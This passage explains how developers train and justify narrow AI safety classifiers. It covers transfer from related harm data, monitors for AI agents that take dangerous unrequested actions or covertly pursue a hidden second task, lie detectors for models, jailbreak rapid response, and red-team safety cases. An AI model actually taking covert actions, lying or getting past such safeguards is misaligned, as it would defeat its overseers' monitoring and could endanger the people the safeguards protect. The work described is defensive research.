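The model is trained to predict a single label token for each long transcript, rather than every token of a written reply as in ordinary fine-tuning, so nobody has to write an explanation of the label. The researchers left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation.

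| Dataset | Approximate size | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Whether the user wants help causing cyber harm |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Whether the user wants help causing chemical harm |
| ControlArena | 4,000 transcripts of AI agents | Whether the agent took a dangerous action that nobody requested |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 reasoning traces | Whether the model was secretly working on a second task |
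| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | Whether the review is positive |

The researchers trained on two of ControlArena's four simulated settings and tested on the other two, so even "direct" training had to carry over to new settings. They chose the film reviews as an unrelated comparison.

### What carried over

The main result is a share of the possible gain in AUC:

share recovered = (AUC after related training − AUC before) / (AUC after direct training − AUC before)

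Training on cyber harm alone recovered 75% of the gain on ControlArena. Training on chemical harm or film reviews helped less. The chemical and cyber conversations came from the same procedure in equal numbers, so cyber harm probably helped more because its subject matter is closer to the misconduct in ControlArena, such as an agent misusing a password.

The cyber dataset was more than ten times as large as the ControlArena one, so each cyber example helped much less than a ControlArena example. Training on the cyber data also recovered only 75% of the gain from direct training. If direct training raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.90, for example, training on the cyber data would raise it to 0.85, and a harmless case would outrank a dangerous one 15% of the time instead of 10%. The ordinary AUC doesn't show how much of that difference falls at the very low false positive rates required for an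 override.

Some of the benefit of training on another kind of harm may have little to do with learning to recognize harm. The model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on Covert Reasoning, which Martin and Roger attribute partly to the untrained model's very poorly calibrated scores on that dataset. Practice at answering 1 or 0 may improve such scores whatever the subject. A developer who sees a gain from training on another kind of harm can check for this by also training a model on irrelevant data.

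Adding data on another kind of harm also helped when the researchers already had some data on the target harm. They kept the ControlArena training set fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber conversations, each with its own question. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on ControlArena and Covert Reasoning even when cyber examples outnumbered ControlArena ones by 14 to 1. The confidence intervals are about 0.04 to 0.05 wide, so the results support a general upward trend better than any particular ratio.

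The training also carried over to other ways of answering. Rewording the question or asking for "yes" or "no" made no difference. When the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned before giving a score, one-token training on cyber harm raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94.

That result suggested a way to train without labels. The model reasons about each case, its conclusions become the labels for one-token training, and the improved model labels the cases again. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This could help a developer who has many cases but few experts to label them, though it can't supply dangerous cases that nobody has collected.

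### Overflowing into other harms

The first failure is the overflowing described earlier, in which the cyber model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation. Every harmful conversation in the training set involved cyber harm, so "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" produced the same labels. The question stated the narrower rule, but the model could fit the data without using the question, which is a form of shortcut learning. The conversations were also generated under instructions to avoid grey areas, which made a crude rule easier to fit.

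Carryover to untrained harms counts as a success when the task is broad. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small guard trained without four randomly chosen risk topics generalised robustly to those topics in testing. The guard only had to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, so recognising harm in general was enough.

When a classifier may override for only one kind of harm, flagging other harms can greatly reduce its precision without changing its score on the usual test. Suppose a million messages contain 100 cyberattack requests and 1,000 requests for other harms. A cyberattack classifier catches 95 of the cyberattack requests but also flags half of the requests for other harms. Even if it never flags a harmless message, only 95 of its 595 flags are correct under its own rule, a precision of 16%. On a test set of only cyberattack requests and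 harmless messages, its precision would be 100%.

A reviewer might welcome the extra 500 flags, but an automatic response designed for cyberattacks may be wrong for them. Claude Fable's cyber and chemistry fallbacks use different models, so a cyber classifier that also flags chemistry requests could send a chemist to the wrong model. If it flags biology requests too, it could block a vetted researcher whom the biology rules would have allowed.

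A classifier can have low precision on a new dataset just because few of the examples are harmful, so low precision doesn't prove that its rule has become too broad. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on one safety dataset kept high recall on three others but had low precision at the same threshold. Only about 7% of the examples in one of the new test sets were toxic. Comparing false positive rates across the datasets would show whether the probes' rule had also become too broad.

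### Sticking to the old question

The second failure appeared when the researchers kept the cyber conversations but changed the question to "is the user French?" The model had answered this correctly before the classification training, but afterwards it kept saying yes when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had learned to flag, which Martin and Roger call sticking.

The problem didn't appear on ControlArena, and the proposed explanation is that the agents' transcripts differ enough from the cyber conversations. A classifier is therefore most likely to fail on a new question when the data resembles its training data. Operators face this risk whenever they change a rule, because their users keep sending the same kinds of messages. If an operator edits the prompt to lift a ban, a classifier that still applies its trained rule will keep blocking people, and if the operator adds a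 ban, it may let through content that was labelled harmless in training.

General benchmarks may not reveal sticking, which occurs when the model is asked new questions about familiar cyber conversations. IFEval, a test of following instructions, contains no such questions, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on it barely changed after training on 42,000 cyber conversations, from 0.854 to 0.856.

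Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a more direct test in *LPG*. They took content that violated a written policy and deleted only the violated rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should not affect the verdicts, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

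Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training weakened the guard's ability to follow rules. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models differ in size as well as training. DynaGuard was much better at finding violations under the full policy, with an F1 of 57 compared with 27 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, so an operator who never changes the policy might still prefer it.

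### What later instruction training repairs

Martin and Roger reduced both failures by training the model on general instructions after the classification training. These instructions cover many different tasks, so a model can't follow them by repeating one learned decision. The same Qwen3 model had written the answers used in this step, so the training didn't also teach it a new style. Afterwards, the model largely stopped overflowing and responded better to changed questions, but its performance on the original cyber task fell slightly.

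The order of training matters because each classification example trains the model on only one token. One experiment used 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens and totaled about 800 million. When the researchers shuffled the two sets together, the classification answers made up about one token in 270,000 and had little influence. When they did all the classification training first, its benefit survived the instruction training at all three model sizes. Giving each classification answer 125 times its normal weight also reduced the dilution.

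The repair slightly lowers accuracy. The developer also has to train the model on hundreds of millions of extra tokens and then measure its error rates again. The method works only for classifiers that take a question as input, which linear probes do not. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models and a few tasks.

### Learning a new rule from a few examples

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) reported that 80 labelled examples could be enough to adapt PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, into a safety classifier for a new set of rules, with state-of-the-art results. The researchers hoped that a small organisation could build a classifier for its own policy within a day.

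A 2024 tutorial from Google applied the idea to hate speech with a much smaller model, Gemma. When the training set grew from 200 examples to 800, the F1 rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, but the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, meaning the chance of ranking a harmless comment above a hateful one fell from 22% to 12%. Google also warns that such classifiers can flag comments merely for naming a group often targeted for abuse. A few hundred examples may contain too few harmless mentions of each group to prevent this.

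Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, set a harder task. They gave PaLM only five randomly chosen examples of a new rule, after training it on four other rules. One of their datasets asks how good or bad an action is, with rules about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and degradation. They held out each rule in turn and tried adding 100 examples borrowed from the other four. These are the averages over the five rules:

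| Training examples for the new rule | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9 |
| Five | 23.4 |
| Five, plus 100 borrowed at random | 24.2 |
| Five, plus the 100 most similar borrowed examples | 37.4 |

A classifier trained on full data for all five rules scored 53.2, so the similar examples closed nearly half of the gap, while random ones closed almost none of it. The similarity measure could be as simple as counting shared words. Similar examples also helped when the first five were an unlucky choice. When Balashankar and colleagues picked the five examples of the harm rule that most resembled the other rules, the F1 was 9.0 without borrowed examples and 32.7 with them.

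The borrowed labels were useful partly because all five rules were about how good or bad an action was, so an example about fairness could keep its label when it was used to teach a rule about loyalty. But a conversation about a cyberattack may have to be relabeled from "harmful" to "not flagged" when it is borrowed to train a chemical classifier.

A developer can also generate more examples from the few it has. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started with one example of each of six ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each, applying the same style to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on these and on harmless conversations, then set its threshold so that it refused no more often than before. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks in the same styles, and by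 a factor of more than 15 for altered versions.

Generating more variations helped a great deal. But the altered attacks were still related to the six originals, so the result shows only that one example can represent many similar cases, not that those cases will include the next new danger.

### Lie detectors that learned the setting

The clearest evidence against easy transfer comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single token, using half of the types of lie for training and the rest for testing. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

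More variety in the training data didn't help. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples and applied only to familiar types of lies. Training on one kind of feigned inability carried over to another, in which a model deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't carry over to lies told while playing a role. Surface similarity predicted these results better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

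A request for a cyberattack is often visible in the text, but a lie depends on what the model believed, which the transcript may not show. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. Both problems may explain why transfer was so much weaker than from cyber harm to ControlArena. Hopkins and colleagues still warn that harm classifiers could have the same weakness. Harms should therefore count as "related" when they look alike in the data, which a developer has to test.

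### Examples that differ in one respect

Several projects choose training examples to try to keep a classifier from generalizing too broadly or too narrowly. To teach a narrow boundary, a developer can pair a dangerous case with a nearly identical harmless one. *SafetyPairs* (2025) does this with images, using an image generator to change only the feature that makes a picture unsafe. Adding the altered pictures to the training data improved small classifiers when examples were scarce.

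Expert labels are most useful for cases near a classifier's decision boundary. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google Research project that replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. The experts mainly labelled cases that were difficult for the model to classify, and the model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. This method requires fewer labels, but it still requires a large pool of cases from which to select the difficult ones.

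A classifier trained only on pairs of a harmful and a harmless case may learn to flag every kind of harm. To prevent this, its training data also needs examples of other harms labelled as out of scope, like the phishing requests used to train Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard trained to distinguish between similar categories, using about 4.4 million samples across 73 categories.

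Treating every harm that a record doesn't name as absent can introduce mistakes, because harms overlap. A request about fraud is often also a request about illegal activity, even if the record names only fraud. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) handles this in a model with 14 categories by treating most unlabelled categories on a harmful record as unknown. Each harmful record counts as a negative example for at most one category, which must be clearly unrelated. A category can't receive more of these negatives than it has positive examples, so that they don't outweigh the few positive examples of a rare harm.

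Testing whether a classifier sticks to one rule requires keeping the case the same and changing the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with images that one policy blocks and another permits. For example, a nude figure might be acceptable in medical teaching but not on a family site. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both policies. A model that blocks everything would score zero on these pairs, although its F1 on an evenly balanced test would be about 67.

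Six specialised image guards scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. A general model with 7 billion parameters scored 4.8, so specialised training can't take all the blame. Song and colleagues then trained that general model with a penalty that compares its "unsafe" scores for the same image under the two policies:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy))

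The margin m is the smallest difference between the two scores that avoids a penalty. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score twice and incurs the full penalty m. Training with this method raised the result from 4.8 to 72.1. The comparison was needed, because further training raised the average F1 from 72.9 to 76.9 with the penalty but lowered it to 59.2 without it.

The trained model was still only 70% accurate under unfamiliar policies, compared with 86% under the kinds of policy it had trained on. People were 90% accurate under the unfamiliar policies. *SingGuard* uses a related method for text and images, changing the rules and then recalculating each label. Some of its examples pair a harmful case with only an irrelevant rule, so the correct label becomes "allowed". Liu and colleagues' training data had no loosened policies of this kind.

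### When borrowed data is worth using

When data on one harm is scarce, borrowing data from another works well if the two harms look alike in the data and the borrowed labels are still correct under the new rule. This is safest when people review the flags, because a slightly broad classifier then just takes up some of their time. If the classifier triggers an automatic override, the developer should include similar harms as negative examples, or accept that the classifier covers them and choose a response that suits them all.

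Training data on other harms is a poor substitute for data on the target harm when the classifier must mainly separate two things that look alike, such as vaccine research and work on a biological weapon. Thousands of obvious requests for other weapons would mostly teach the classifier a general idea of danger, which could make it more likely to flag the vaccine researcher's questions. A few hundred matched cases near the boundary, labelled by specialists, would probably be more useful.

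Using related data for training leaves more real examples for the test, where related data can't replace them. A developer with 200 real dangerous cases might train on 180 and test on 20. If the classifier caught all 20, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that recall was at least 86%. If related data let the developer train on 50 real cases and test on 150, catching all 150 would support a claim of at least 98%.

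## Two safety arguments for letting a classifier override

A developer who shows that a classifier catches at least 98% of test cases still has to explain why that is enough to let it brake a car or block a user. Engineers explain this in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which limits the argument to one application in one environment.

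The writer starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is supported by a test result, a design document or an expert's judgement. For example, "This brake is safe on this road" might depend on the claims that the detector finds pedestrians, that it ignores other objects, and that the test images resemble the road. A critic can then challenge one small claim and see which larger claims depend on it.

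Companies seldom publish their safety arguments, so complete public examples are rare. One covers an emergency brake in a simulated car, and another covers safeguards that block requests to an imaginary company's AI assistant.

### A brake for one kind of road

SMIRK is a research prototype that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle.

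A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car would hit one within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. When the network finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

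The braking system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking" for something else. Borg and colleagues rated a miss as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and they judged that the driver could not counteract it. The anomaly detector is therefore allowed only to cancel braking, not start it.

The permitted conditions are narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

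Under these conditions, the developers could list nearly everything a pedestrian might do. Someone can cross from the left or the right, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 560 combinations. Walking along the road adds 56 more. Borg and colleagues ran all 616 with each of eight simulated people, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, instead of a pedestrian. Nobody could make such a list for a city street, so the same amount of data would support a much weaker claim there.

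They also used different simulated people and shapes for training, development testing and the final test. They trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus a cylinder, and tested it during development on two other adults, a sphere and a cone. Engineers who had not built the detector ran the final test, which used a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid. Because the sets don't overlap, the detector can't pass by recognising people from its training images. However, the 208,884 images in the final test show only three different people.

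The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence. The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within the permitted conditions. The supporting claims are that the requirements are right, the data are suitable, the training was sound, and the component still works once it is part of the car.

### What the final test found

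Borg and colleagues tested the pedestrian detector with and without the anomaly detector:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

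The pedestrian detector alone raised too many false alarms. The developers had set its threshold to keep false positives at 0.1% on images held back from the training scenarios, but the rate was 0.42% in the development test and 0.21% in the final one. With the anomaly detector added, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid and met the limit. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, so braking would have been correct.

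The change that produced this improvement also raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, nearly 18 times as many.

Whether the complete system passes in the last row of the table also depends on which version of the requirement applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit.

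A limit per image is also easy to misread, just as an error rate per video frame is. The camera takes about 40 images of an object on a four-second collision course, so a 0.1% false positive rate per image could make SMIRK brake for up to one harmless object in 25. A requirement stated per encounter would be easier to judge.

### The road worker

About 92% of the misses added by the anomaly detector involved one person, the road worker. Across all distances, SMIRK missed him in 54 images without the detector and 2,600 with it. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The road worker's working clothes probably looked too different from the casual and business clothes in the training data.

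All of the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where the test contained roughly 29,000 images of the road worker. His miss rate there was therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met the limit for all pedestrians together and for children, whom they considered the hardest group. They give no separate figure for the road worker, although road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in front of a car on a country road. Borg and colleagues also require that detection not depend on a pedestrian's appearance.

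SMIRK's design makes these errors worse because the anomaly detector keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it, so one wrong rejection cancels braking for the rest of the encounter.

Adding the road worker to the training data would probably fix this error. But the developers would then need someone new for the final test, perhaps a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a woman in a long coat, and the simulator's catalogue contains only eight people.

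The driving tests did not expose the problem. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that covered every pair of conditions, such as a child at close range, and repeated each scenario with small random changes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The road worker appeared in four of the 25, or eight runs counting the repeats. A fault that affected 9% of encounters with him would have a 47% chance of not appearing in eight independent runs.

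The evidence against ghost braking is also limited at this level. SMIRK never braked for a shape in 26 runs, but by the rule of three, its ghost-braking rate could still be as high as 11%.

### What the simulator leaves out

In the simulator, nothing appears on the road unless someone has scripted it. Borg and colleagues say this limits the value of their harmless examples in particular. A real camera would record plastic bags, deer, shadows and road signs, whereas SMIRK's camera recorded five shapes and some moving clouds. The radar was also simplified, so all the pedestrians reflected it in the same way and all the shapes reflected it like a sphere. The same team had earlier found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

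A real car would also have to detect when it had left the permitted conditions. An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole camera image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out a strange object because the object took up too little of the image. The developers therefore restricted it to the area around the detected object, which helped it reject cones but made it less suited to detecting nightfall.

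Borg and colleagues worked from a draft of ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. The final version came out later in 2022. In 2024 it was followed by ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. That year the US road safety regulator also adopted FMVSS 127, a rule on automatic emergency braking that includes pedestrian tests in both daylight and darkness and separate tests for false braking. SMIRK's safety case covers only daylight. Even a case that followed all the standards would need its own argument that the evidence is sufficient, because, as Borg and colleagues point out, standards of this kind leave each company to make that argument and to decide how to collect the evidence.

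### How an out-of-distribution detector works

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an out-of-distribution detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image by about 97% and then tries to rebuild it. The network learned to do this on familiar images, so it should rebuild them well and unfamiliar ones badly. The unfamiliarity score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values of the original, x, and those of the rebuilt image, x′:

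score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects an object if the score is above 0.004. A lower threshold would reject more strange shapes but also more people in unusual clothes, so the developer has to measure both the detector's false positive rate and its false negative rate. The detector can also fail completely in some conditions. At close range, the scores for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped so much that the developers turned the detector off for objects within ten metres of the car.

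The score measures how unusual an input looks, not how dangerous it is. The right response to an unusual input depends on the system. SMIRK treats an unfamiliar object as a reason not to brake, while a chatbot developer might choose to block an unfamiliar prompt.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, takes the chatbot approach. Its method, T3, trains only on safe prompts, about 40,000 in total, so it needs no unsafe examples. Three language models convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. T3 then measures where a new prompt lies relative to the safe ones. For example, one measure draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its neighbours, and checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls. A statistical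 model of these measurements turns them into a score.

The table shows how many safe prompts each method would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The T3 figures are for one of its two versions.

| Harmful test set | T3 | Best of the other methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social media posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
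| AdvBench, blunt harmful requests | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest, prompts close to the boundary | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The result on OffensEval is impressive, but the comparison may be easier than it looks. The safe prompts came from the same collections of chatbot instructions as T3's training data, while the harmful texts were social media posts. A detector could do well by recognising such posts, just as the pneumonia detector did well by recognising hospitals. Ganguly and colleagues would have to measure how often T3 flags harmless posts to rule this out. On HarmBench, where the harmful texts are also requests, like the safe ones, T3 would flag more than half of the safe prompts.

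On OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that look risky, T3's false positive rate was 22% or 25%, depending on the version, compared with 15% for a small LlamaGuard model. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 200 would be correct even at a 2% false positive rate.

T3 is practical for a developer with little data because it performed well on most tests with only 500 safe examples. Checking a reply every 20 tokens slowed the main model by at most 6%. Its scores would probably be most useful for choosing which conversations a person or a stronger classifier should examine.

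### When unfamiliarity cannot be learned

Theoretical work gives a reason to doubt that a better score will solve the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. The task counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best detector in its family, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the AUC.

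They proved that no algorithm can achieve this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, two companies might train detectors on identical collections of harmless biology questions, some of them about growing viruses. At one company, everyone who later asks about growing viruses works on vaccines, while at the other, most are planning an attack. Because the training data are the same, the algorithm produces the same detector for both companies, and its decision on virus questions is wrong for at least one of them. More harmless examples would not help, because the two training sets would still be identical.

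Detection can fail even without overlap. Fang and colleagues found that, for a standard type of neural network, detection can succeed in general only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Their results are more encouraging when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. SMIRK easily rejected cubes, and T3 separated social media posts from instructions, but SMIRK struggled with people, and T3 with requests, that differed from familiar ones in only a few respects.

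Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the earlier theory is too pessimistic because such detectors work reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, which allows the amount of data an algorithm needs to vary from one situation to another, and several of the earlier negative results become positive. This does little to help someone writing a safety case, who has to show that the available data are enough for the situation at hand.

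### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The second safety case concerns people who deliberately try to get past a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause a large-scale disaster. The company protects the assistant with refusal training, classifiers that read requests and replies, identity checks, account bans and quick fixes for known weaknesses. It has to show that the protected assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

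Recall alone cannot show this, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of the ways to phrase a dangerous request. An attacker who rewords it at random needs about 20 attempts on average, which might take an hour. If one of those attempts reveals a trick that works on every request, the remaining requests take almost no time. The safety case therefore measures how long it takes people to get dangerous requests answered.

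Experts first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-team members then try to get these requests answered, and the company records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. The company also estimates how much time account bans would add. It uses the records and this estimate to calculate E(r), the extra time a person needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

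The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, D the damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long they are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after working for time t. The expected damage per year is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t) by delaying progress. An attacker who completes Q requests a day with an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to complete r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time needed to reach the same chance of success, and some people will have given up by then. The company subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant from the risk with the protected assistant.

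In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack. The work requires 100 answers, and an attacker can get five a day from an unprotected assistant. Those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success, and the others have no chance.

| Situation | Days needed | People willing to work that long | Successful attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 10% | 1.0 | – |
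| Safeguards that take 30 days to evade | 50 | 12% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards that take 10 days to evade | 30 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| No safeguards | 20 | 40% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

If the company's limit were 0.5 added attacks a year, the stronger safeguards would pass and the weaker ones would fail. The method's advantage is that a manager can use this result to decide whether to release the assistant, which they couldn't do knowing only that "testers needed 30 days".

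### Which assumptions carry the weight

The estimate depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure. If 20% of attackers in the example were willing to work for 50 days, instead of 12%, the assistant would add 1.0 successful attacks a year, five times as many, with the same test results. In the safety case, experts estimate how long attackers would persist, how many there are and how much damage they would do. "Expert assessment" is also the evidence for several other claims, including that the test requests are representative.

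The formula also rests on the simplifying assumptions that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. An assistant might also encourage people who would never have started, which would raise a. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. They also warn that overly conservative tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

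The assumptions about the red team are easier to defend, because the company controls the conditions. It hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers may attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. Apart from routine repairs that would also happen in use, the company must not train its classifiers on the testers' attempts, because the safeguards would then become good at stopping these particular testers.

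Like SMIRK's restriction to a rural road, the restriction to novices narrows the claim to one that the available evidence can support. The calculation excludes well-funded groups with trained scientists, so the company must show separately that the assistant would not add unacceptable risk by helping them. The evidence for this is again expert judgement.

### What triggers a response after release

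Once the assistant is public, far more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company follow three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, with internet access and money to buy methods that criminals are selling. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

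The forecast has to trigger the response, because a company that waited until the current risk crossed the limit would exceed it while making repairs. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk rose gradually because attackers still needed time to do the work, and it crossed the limit after about three months. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes only a few days, as some cyberattacks might, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

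SMIRK's safety case contains much less about what happens after release. It relies on the anomaly detector to reject strange inputs and on the driver to take over. It has no risk forecast or repair deadline, and Borg and colleagues leave the question of how to update the case to future research. A product based on SMIRK would need both a forecast and a deadline, for example to respond if road workers started wearing a new kind of jacket.

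The UK government's AI Security Institute had already set out five general steps for such work in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and Clymer and colleagues follow them. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and argues that all of this is sufficient. Writing the requirement first matters most for a narrow classifier, because a developer who starts with the test results can easily choose a requirement that the classifier happens to meet.

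SMIRK's developers wrote their requirements in advance but took several numbers from earlier research. The 93% detection requirement, for instance, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Meeting it shows the detector matches its specification, but not how many pedestrians the detector would save or how many crashes it would cause. The misuse case sets a limit on harm first and derives the safeguards from it, which is the better order, even though it relies on much less certain numbers.

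### Who pays for a false alarm

When SMIRK brakes for something that isn't there, the people in the car and anyone driving behind may be injured. Its safety case therefore limits false braking as well as misses, and its developers accepted 18 times as many close-range misses to reduce false braking. Whether they struck the right balance is debatable, but both error rates are available for comparison.

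The misuse case has no such balance, because its formula for risk contains no term for harmless requests. An assistant that refused every question would pass easily. A company has a commercial reason not to refuse everything, but this protects large groups of customers better than small ones. The company loses little revenue if a classifier blocks most toxicologists and hardly anyone else. A safety case for an override should therefore include a claim that false alarms stay below a set limit for the people most likely to trigger them. The limit can be looser when the override only switches the user to a weaker model.

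### Pedestrians do not look for weaknesses

Borg and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their safety case, as ISO 21448 does. Ordinary pedestrians do not choose clothes to defeat the detector, so if the road and the people on it stay the same, last year's error rate is still a reasonable guide to next year's.

An error rate for a misuse classifier goes out of date much faster than one for the brake, because attackers change what they send whenever a weakness is published. A fixed test set also becomes less informative as developers fix the failures it reveals. The safety argument for a misuse classifier therefore depends on repeatedly measuring how much effort people need to get past it, while a fixed set of images can be enough for the brake. An out-of-distribution detector is also a weaker safeguard against misuse than it might appear, because an attacker can make a dangerous request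 look typical.

### Running the classifier without power

Before a classifier is allowed to override, its operator can run it silently on real inputs and record what it would have done. This tests the classifier in real conditions without harming anyone. If an automatic brake would have engaged, but the driver did not brake and the car passed safely, the operator has probably found a case of ghost braking. A fleet that covered three million kilometres without such a case could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per million kilometres in similar conditions. SMIRK would be tested on whatever appears on real country roads instead of on five scripted shapes.

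Misses are harder to count. If a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian and the silent system has not reacted, that suggests a miss, but the system might have reacted half a second later if the driver had not braked. Such events are also rare, so a fleet may need years to collect enough of them to estimate the miss rate separately for children or road workers.

For a chatbot, running the classifier silently shows how often it would intervene and which kinds of users it would affect. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment produced this kind of figure. But a chatbot has no equivalent of a car's driver, whose behaviour shows whether a flag was right, so people still have to read the flagged conversations. Misses stay hidden unless testers insert conversations that the classifier should flag.

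A silent trial also doesn't measure how people respond to being blocked. A harmless user might rephrase the question, give up or move to a competitor, and an attacker might use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Clymer and colleagues face a small version of this problem with account bans. In their main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, but lets them continue, because real bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. The company therefore needs a second test, with other people, to measure how long it takes to get around a real ban.

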